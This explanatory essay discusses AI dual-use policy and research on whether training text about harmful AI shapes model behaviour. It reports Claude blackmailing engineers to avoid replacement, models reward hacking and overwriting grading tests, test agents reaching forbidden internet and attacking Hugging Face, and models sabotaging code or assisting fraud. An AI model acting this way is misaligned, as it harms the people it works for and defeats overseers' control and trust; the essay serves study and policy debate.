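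| Incident reports | Alert others to new methods of attack | Reveal patterns that one developer might miss |

Publication limits are most useful when a single release would make an ability impossible to take back, as happens with a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Hanke and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, users can also train the model further to restore abilities its developer left out. Secrecy about a model's failures has a drawback, however, because other developers may need the details to avoid repeating them. It is harder to decide whether tests should be kept secret. The agents that attacked Hugging Face expected a scorer because they had read about their test, so hiding such details might have removed one reason for the attack, but it would also have made it harder for outsiders to judge the test's quality.

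Export controls restrict what crosses a country's borders. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it more expensive for Chinese companies to train large models. In January 2025 it also announced controls on exporting the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, then abandoned them in May. Such rules don't address an agent that escapes from a test in California. The bird-flu dispute suggests they could also make it harder to share information with people who need it, since the board's compromise was to share the details with selected scientists, some of them abroad. A company that wanted to warn a foreign software maintainer about a new kind of attack might have to ask its export lawyers first.

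Tests before release provide evidence about both misuse and models acting on their own, but measuring what an attacker could do with a model is itself risky. The company often has to switch off the safeguards that would make the model refuse, so the model is at its most capable and least restrained while it works on a task that involves breaking into computers.

Reports of accidents and near misses are routine in biology. Under current rules, institutions funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) must report significant problems within 30 days and possible exposures in the most secure laboratories immediately, according to NIH (2026). Draft rules would require reports of every incident in those laboratories. Reporting possible exposures matters because a torn glove reveals a risk even if the researcher stays healthy. An equivalent rule for AI would cover OpenAI's email scripts, which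 never ran. The European Code calls for signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether a thief takes a model's files or the model copies them out of the company itself. Biology's rules also show how reporting can fall short, since most private laboratories have no such duty.

### Why limits on users don't protect against tests

The expected number of incidents in which an agent does unauthorized harm can be written as

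$$E = r_T N_T + r_C N_C$$

where $N_T$ is the number of runs in a developer's tests, $N_C$ is the number of runs by customers, and $r_T$ and $r_C$ are the chances of an incident in each. Suppose a company makes 200,000 test runs with weakened safeguards and one in 50,000 goes wrong. That gives four incidents. Its customers make 10 million runs with full safeguards, of which one in a million goes wrong, giving ten more. If the company now restricts the model to a tenth of its customers' use, the total falls from 14 to 5. It can't fall below four however few customers the company has, because the other four incidents happen before or apart from any sale.

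The numbers are invented, but the Hugging Face and British incidents both happened in tests with weaker safeguards than ordinary customers get. A company that holds back a powerful model may also keep testing and using it internally for months, which adds to $N_T$. This doesn't justify releasing the model, since restricting access prevented nine incidents in the example and would also have kept the model from criminals. But withholding a model only limits what outsiders can do with it.

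The H5N1 dispute had the same structure. Redacting the papers addressed the risk from outside readers, while the moratorium addressed the risk from the laboratory work itself. Biologists manage the laboratory risk by matching the building, equipment and training to the danger of the pathogen, and by requiring approval before work starts. An AI developer could likewise require approval before testing a model for dangerous abilities. Reviewers would ask what the AI agents can access, who is watching them, what happens if a task turns out to be impossible, and who can stop the run at night.

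Some dual-use questions would be harder to answer for general-purpose AI models than in biology. Hanke and colleagues argue that review before training works well for many biological models because their purpose is known from the start. EVEScape, for example, was meant to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, so its builders could say in advance what it might do. General-purpose models acquire dangerous abilities that nobody intended, and a tendency to cheat is even harder to foresee. A review before training would therefore miss a lot, and the company would need another review before each risky test, when it knows more about the model.

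The rule for pathogens requires scientists to stop and report within 24 hours. A similar rule might have helped at OpenAI, where a team noticed forbidden internet access weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But people don't report incidents they don't recognize, so the rule would need a low threshold, such as any contact between a test agent and the outside internet that the test plan didn't allow.

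Several measures protect against both human misuse and AI acting alone because they work regardless of who is responsible. Strong protection of a model's files stops thieves and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Live monitoring can catch a criminal customer or a runaway agent, and repairing flaws in widely used software protects against human and AI attackers. Checks outside AI companies can also address both dangers. Nextgov reports that in June 2026, technology executives including Sam Altman and Dario Amodei called for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders. By November, the United States had imposed new rules on such orders. A supplier that refuses to sell a dangerous sequence would stop a terrorist or an AI agent ordering it for its own reasons.

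Such screening can also fail. Hanke and colleagues describe research in which AI models redesigned proteins so that screening software no longer recognized them. The researchers found that suppliers could update the software to catch the redesigned proteins, which did not work well enough in laboratory tests. Screening still seems worth having, as long as someone keeps trying to defeat it and reports the results.

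### The case against the category

One objection is that nearly everything is dual use. Brackmann and colleagues accept that most research could be misused in some way, and Fritz Haber's work led to both fertilizer and poison gas. Officials could use such a broad category as a pretext to restrict any research they dislike. Ekins, who favours more oversight, asks in his slides whether politicians would use limits on AI as part of a broader attack on science. The American Society for Microbiology thinks the 2026 policy already defines some categories too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

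Supporters reply that a review requires more than the possibility of misuse. The usual test combines a particular outcome, a minimum likelihood and a severe harm, and Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of biological models to meet their version. This is a good reply to the charge that the category covers everything, but only if the wording is precise. The American policy's phrase "significant negative societal consequences" could describe a pandemic or the loss of a major export market. Reviewers may also flag too little. Before 2012, they rarely found any research to be of concern, which could mean either that little of it was dangerous or that they weren't looking hard enough.

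A second objection is that restrictions slow down the people who protect everyone else. The advisory board partly accepted this in 2012, when it decided that knowing the H5N1 mutations might improve surveillance. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) make a similar complaint about the ban on funding. In computer security, a large bank may get early access to a model that finds flaws, while a hospital or a volunteer who maintains an important program waits. Attackers can use stolen or freely published models without approval.

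Those who restrict access say they are giving defenders a head start. The argument holds if defenders can find and repair the worst flaws before attackers get a comparable model. Knowing about a flaw doesn't protect a company until the flaw is repaired, and hospitals are often slow to install updates. Restricting access is therefore easiest to justify when it has an end date and when the defenders with early access repair software that others use too. The pathogen policy makes some allowance for urgent work, with reviews in 30 days or less during a health emergency or for national security.

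The objection about power is harder to answer. If only a few companies and government agencies may use the most capable models, those companies decide who can defend themselves, and they gain a commercial advantage from calling their product too dangerous to sell. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes such secrecy seem natural. A government with exclusive access could also misuse the technology, and controls designed on the assumption that only customers are suspect offer no protection against this.

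Defenders of restricted access can point out that publishing a model can't be undone, while a restriction can be lifted later. That is a strong reason to wait when the possible harm is severe, but it doesn't show who should decide how long. The federal review board in biology is a partial precedent. Its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and it must publish a yearly account of its recommendations. AI companies could let a similar body set the criteria for access and hear appeals from those they turn away, with places reserved for academics and small organizations.

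Outside access also affects whether anyone discovers misalignment. Researchers have far fewer chances to see whether a behaviour recurs when a model has 50 approved users than when it has millions. Independent testers could make up for some of this if the developer lets them run the model enough times, see what it did and publish what went wrong.

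## Whether frightening text about AI changes how models behave

Fears about AI may also affect AI systems, because companies train language models on text that includes film plots, news about rogue agents and researchers' predictions of deception. A model might learn from such text how an AI is supposed to behave, and then behave that way. In 2025, Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, described this concern in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* and asked for experiments to test it.

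### How a story could become behaviour

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a company trains a model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. The result is called a base model. To predict a story about AI, the model has to learn what AI characters usually do, much as it has to learn that detectives question suspects. In post-training, the company then trains the model on sample conversations and rewards good answers. It also tells the model that it is an AI assistant, which could link the model's own answers to those AI characters. Post-training teaches better behaviour, but it can't cover every situation, and in an unfamiliar one the model may act like those characters.

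In simplified form, the chance of a harmful act is

$$P(\text{harm}) = \sum_c P(c \mid \text{prompt})\,P(\text{harm} \mid c)$$

where $c$ is a character the model might play. Suppose there are only two, a helpful assistant that does harm 1% of the time and a film villain that does so 80% of the time. If the base model plays the villain in 10% of cases, it does harm in about 9%. Post-training that cuts the villain's share to 1% brings this down to about 2%. But if a prompt reads like the opening of a thriller and raises the villain's share to 30%, the chance of harm jumps to about 25%.

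### Training models from scratch

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea most directly in *Alignment Pretraining*, by training models that differed mainly in the AI-related text in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model got ordinary web text. Another got web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, along with negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans; the filter flagged about 9% of the text. Other models got ordinary text plus artificial documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, in which an AI chose either a harmful or an acceptable option. These documents made up about 1% of the text. In some versions, the researchers added them only at the end of pretraining.

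The models then answered 4,174 questions with two options each. One question was whether a model designing its successor would make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind for each of the 2,671 "article" questions and none for the other 1,503, the "textbook" questions. The table shows how often the models chose the harmful option. For the last column, the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

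| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Harmful AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Harmful AI added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Scores of 45% and 51% are both close to the 50% a model would get by guessing, so the difference between them is less impressive than it looks. The model trained on ordinary text also favoured one answer position more strongly than the others did. Because the researchers presented each question in both orders, this habit pushes its score towards 50% and may explain part of the gap between it and the filtered model. Guessing can't explain the 74%, however, or the very low scores of the models trained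 on text about well-behaved AI.

After post-training, the model that had read about harmful AI throughout pretraining chose the harmful option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When the harmful documents came at the end of pretraining, post-training removed much, but not all, of their effect. In a forum post also called *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reports that further training on harmless material moved models back towards their earlier rates of harmful choices.

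The article questions closely resembled the added documents, so a model could score high on them largely by remembering what it had read. The textbook questions are a better test, and the harmful documents made no difference to those scores when spread throughout pretraining. But the same AI system generated both sets of questions, in the same format and on similar subjects. The models also only had to pick an answer, which is much easier than carrying out a deception. The researchers trained each model only once because of the cost, so they could not measure how much the results would vary by chance.

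### Documents about cheating

In an earlier Anthropic experiment, reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues used documents that described bad behaviour without giving examples of it. The behaviour was *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. With the help of an AI model, they wrote two sets of artificial documents, one claiming that Claude always reward hacks when it can and the other that it never does. Both sets used words such as "reward" about equally often, so any difference in their effects would come from the claims and not the vocabulary.

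The researchers continued training several base models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, for example by praising a product more than its specifications justified. In the largest model of one series, whose size Anthropic did not disclose, cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude cheats, and fell to 3.5% after training on those that said it doesn't. A separate model, Haiku, showed a similar pattern. Two smaller models did not fully follow it, and the researchers could not explain one of the exceptions.

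Serious cheating remained rare. After light further training, the Haiku model that had read about cheating tried to overwrite the test grading its code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set of documents. Training closer to what Anthropic used for its products removed this increase and most of the increase in deception, though some flattery of users' political views remained. Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary and say they used an unrealistic amount of text, 150 million tokens for the documents about cheating, all at the end of pretraining.

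### Attempts to repeat the results in larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI trained a model about as large as its o4-mini on some of Tice and colleagues' documents, with mixed results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares three versions of this model. One was trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, one on the same amount about harmful AI, and one on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to solve mathematics and programming problems, without safety training, which might have hidden the effects.

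On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on text about AI mostly behaved alike, and at least as well as the third. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on text about harmful AI did better than the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. In tests of the models as agents, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of text about AI misbehaviour may make it easier for a model to learn from later training what to avoid. It remains interested in the approach and acknowledges that other documents, or more of them, might work better.

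*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) suggests why the effects may fade. It tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on assigning crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some models first trained on 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When the charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, this model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

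The charter has nothing to do with frightening stories, and most of these results come from a single training run. Still, they suggest that a small amount of later training can outweigh a large amount of earlier text. If so, fiction about hostile machines would be less worrying, but kinder stories would also offer weak protection when later training rewards the wrong behaviour.

### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

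Anthropic gives stories a larger role. In one test, Claude read a fictional company's emails and found that the company planned to replace it and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) reports that versions of Claude resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened their goals or existence. In May 2026 Anthropic attributed the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Elon Musk jokingly asked whether Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, was to blame, and added, "Maybe me too."

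The research behind the announcement was more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally encouraged blackmail or had failed to teach Claude what to do in such a situation. They concluded that it was largely the second, and that Claude had fallen back on what it learned in pretraining and treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had another name, which suggests that some of its good behaviour was tied to the character called Claude.

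Researchers also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about admirable AI systems. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not simply memorized the right answer. In separate experiments, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through further training with rewards.

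This is good evidence that text can improve behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because text could improve the behaviour whatever had caused it. To test the cause, researchers would have to remove the hostile stories and train the model again, as Tice and colleagues did with their small models. Kutasov and colleagues write only that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction.

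Fiction also had different effects in the two projects. Tice and colleagues tried adding long stories about kind AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, and found them much less effective than short documents about specific dilemmas. They suggest this may be because most of a novel is about other things, or because their models were too small to apply its lessons elsewhere. Anthropic's stories may have been more useful because they explained their characters' reasons for acting well.

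The blackmail test may have encouraged a dramatic response. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the point of the exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers" that would make the risk feel real. A scenario that vivid may also be so much like a thriller that a model continues it as one.

### Other reasons a model might misbehave

Rewards in training can produce bad behaviour even when stories have little influence. When Hu and colleagues rewarded cheating in a simple training exercise, every model cheated more, whatever text it had been trained on before. Models trained on text about cheating differed mainly in reasoning more often about maximizing their reward. In September 2026, Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* that Anthropic had deliberately trained a model to seek rewards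 to see how badly it would behave. Rewards are also a simpler explanation than film plots for the attack on Hugging Face.

Text and rewards can also jointly shape a model's behaviour. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that models which learned to cheat in training began to misbehave in other ways too. The blog post *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) quotes their explanation that the models had learned from text that cheating and misalignment go together. Adding one line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable prevented the wider misbehaviour. The blogger replied that this was not a fix, because it depended on the wording of a prompt. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), training on documents that broke the link between cheating and bad character also worked. If this is right, a model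 may learn to cheat from its rewards and learn from text what sort of character a cheat has.

Another possible cause is the goal a user gives the model. Kutasov and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of a model that had been serving "American interests" and chose blackmail because being decommissioned would stop it from serving them. The same logic applies to Russell's coffee robot, and it doesn't depend on stories about villainous AI. But the model could also have picked up that argument from text.

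Models may also imitate people in general. Novels, emails and court records describe many people who lie or make threats to keep their jobs. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that a few steps of training on harmless text written by people made GPT-4o's answers slightly incoherent and misaligned. Tice and colleagues' filtered model was trained on little text about AI but still chose the harmful option in 31% of article questions, though some of those choices may have been guesses. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) is more sceptical about the whole subject, arguing that such stories "say more about us than they do about language models".

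These explanations predict different things. If hostile AI characters are the main cause, removing them should help more than removing an equal number of human villains, and the misbehaviour should resemble the stories. Nobody seems to have tested the first prediction. On the second, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. This behaviour only partly resembles the stories, since sabotage is common in films about AI but coaching whistleblowers is not.

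### The effect of one film or news story

None of these experiments measured the effect of a single work, but the amounts of text they used can be compared with the length of one. A film script might contain 30,000 tokens. The harmful documents that Tice and colleagues spread through training came to 5.5 billion tokens, or more than 180,000 scripts. They raised the rate of harmful choices by six percentage points on questions that matched the documents and not at all on the others. Their late addition of 500 million tokens, or nearly 17,000 scripts, had a much larger effect. Hu and colleagues saw most of their effect within 59 million tokens, or about 2,000 scripts, but all of that text was about Claude by name and the model read it in one continuous run. A commercial model learns from trillions of tokens, so any one script is a tiny fraction of its training text.

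A famous film also inspires reviews, summaries and arguments, so it could influence a model much more than its script alone would. But on present evidence nobody can trace a model's behaviour to *The Terminator*, and no experiment supports the claim that one news story made a model dangerous. It is more plausible that thousands of similar texts together affect how a model behaves.

Specialized texts may be an exception. The Anthropic researchers quoted in the blog post saw signs that data from earlier alignment papers had influenced their model in some tests. Such data can describe a test in detail, which gives a model something specific to copy when it faces a similar test. A document can also influence an agent that wasn't trained on it but reads it while working, as the paper about their test influenced the agents at Hugging Face.

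### Filter, add or leave alone

Turner proposed that AI companies test ways of reducing the effect and adopt whatever works. One option is filtering text about misaligned AI out of the training data. Tice and colleagues' filter helped, but adding documents about well-behaved AI helped far more. Combining the two lowered the rate of harmful choices on article questions only from 9% to 4%. Filtering may also make a model less useful for detecting deceptive AI, since it would never have read about it. Tice and colleagues see a better case for filtering narrow material, such as descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because those descriptions could help the model work out when someone is watching.

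Adding text is easier, and supporters have begun to produce it. *Special Persona Training* reports "mildly positive" first results from a project that writes fiction about benevolent AI for models to learn from. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, argues on cultural grounds for giving models a better "imagination diet". The loss of ability seems modest, since Tice and colleagues found that the added documents lowered average scores on general ability tests by two to four percentage points. False confidence is a bigger danger, because Baines and colleagues' model still generated praise for its charter after it had largely stopped following it. Developers could also use the method to instil whatever values they preferred, including bad ones.

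*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post prompted by Hu and colleagues' results, asks writers to hold back, warning that published descriptions of how AI might do harm could make AI more likely to do it. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* doubted that self-censorship could matter among trillions of other training tokens. Another commenter feared that people would use the idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warns about AI. Turner himself told a reporter that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

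Silence also has drawbacks that are easier to establish than its benefits. If OpenAI had kept quiet about Hugging Face, voters and legislators would have known less about what they were being asked to regulate. A compromise is to publish such material but mark it so that AI companies can leave it out of their training data. This depends on the companies' cooperation, but they choose their training data, and people can still read a document that has been excluded from it.
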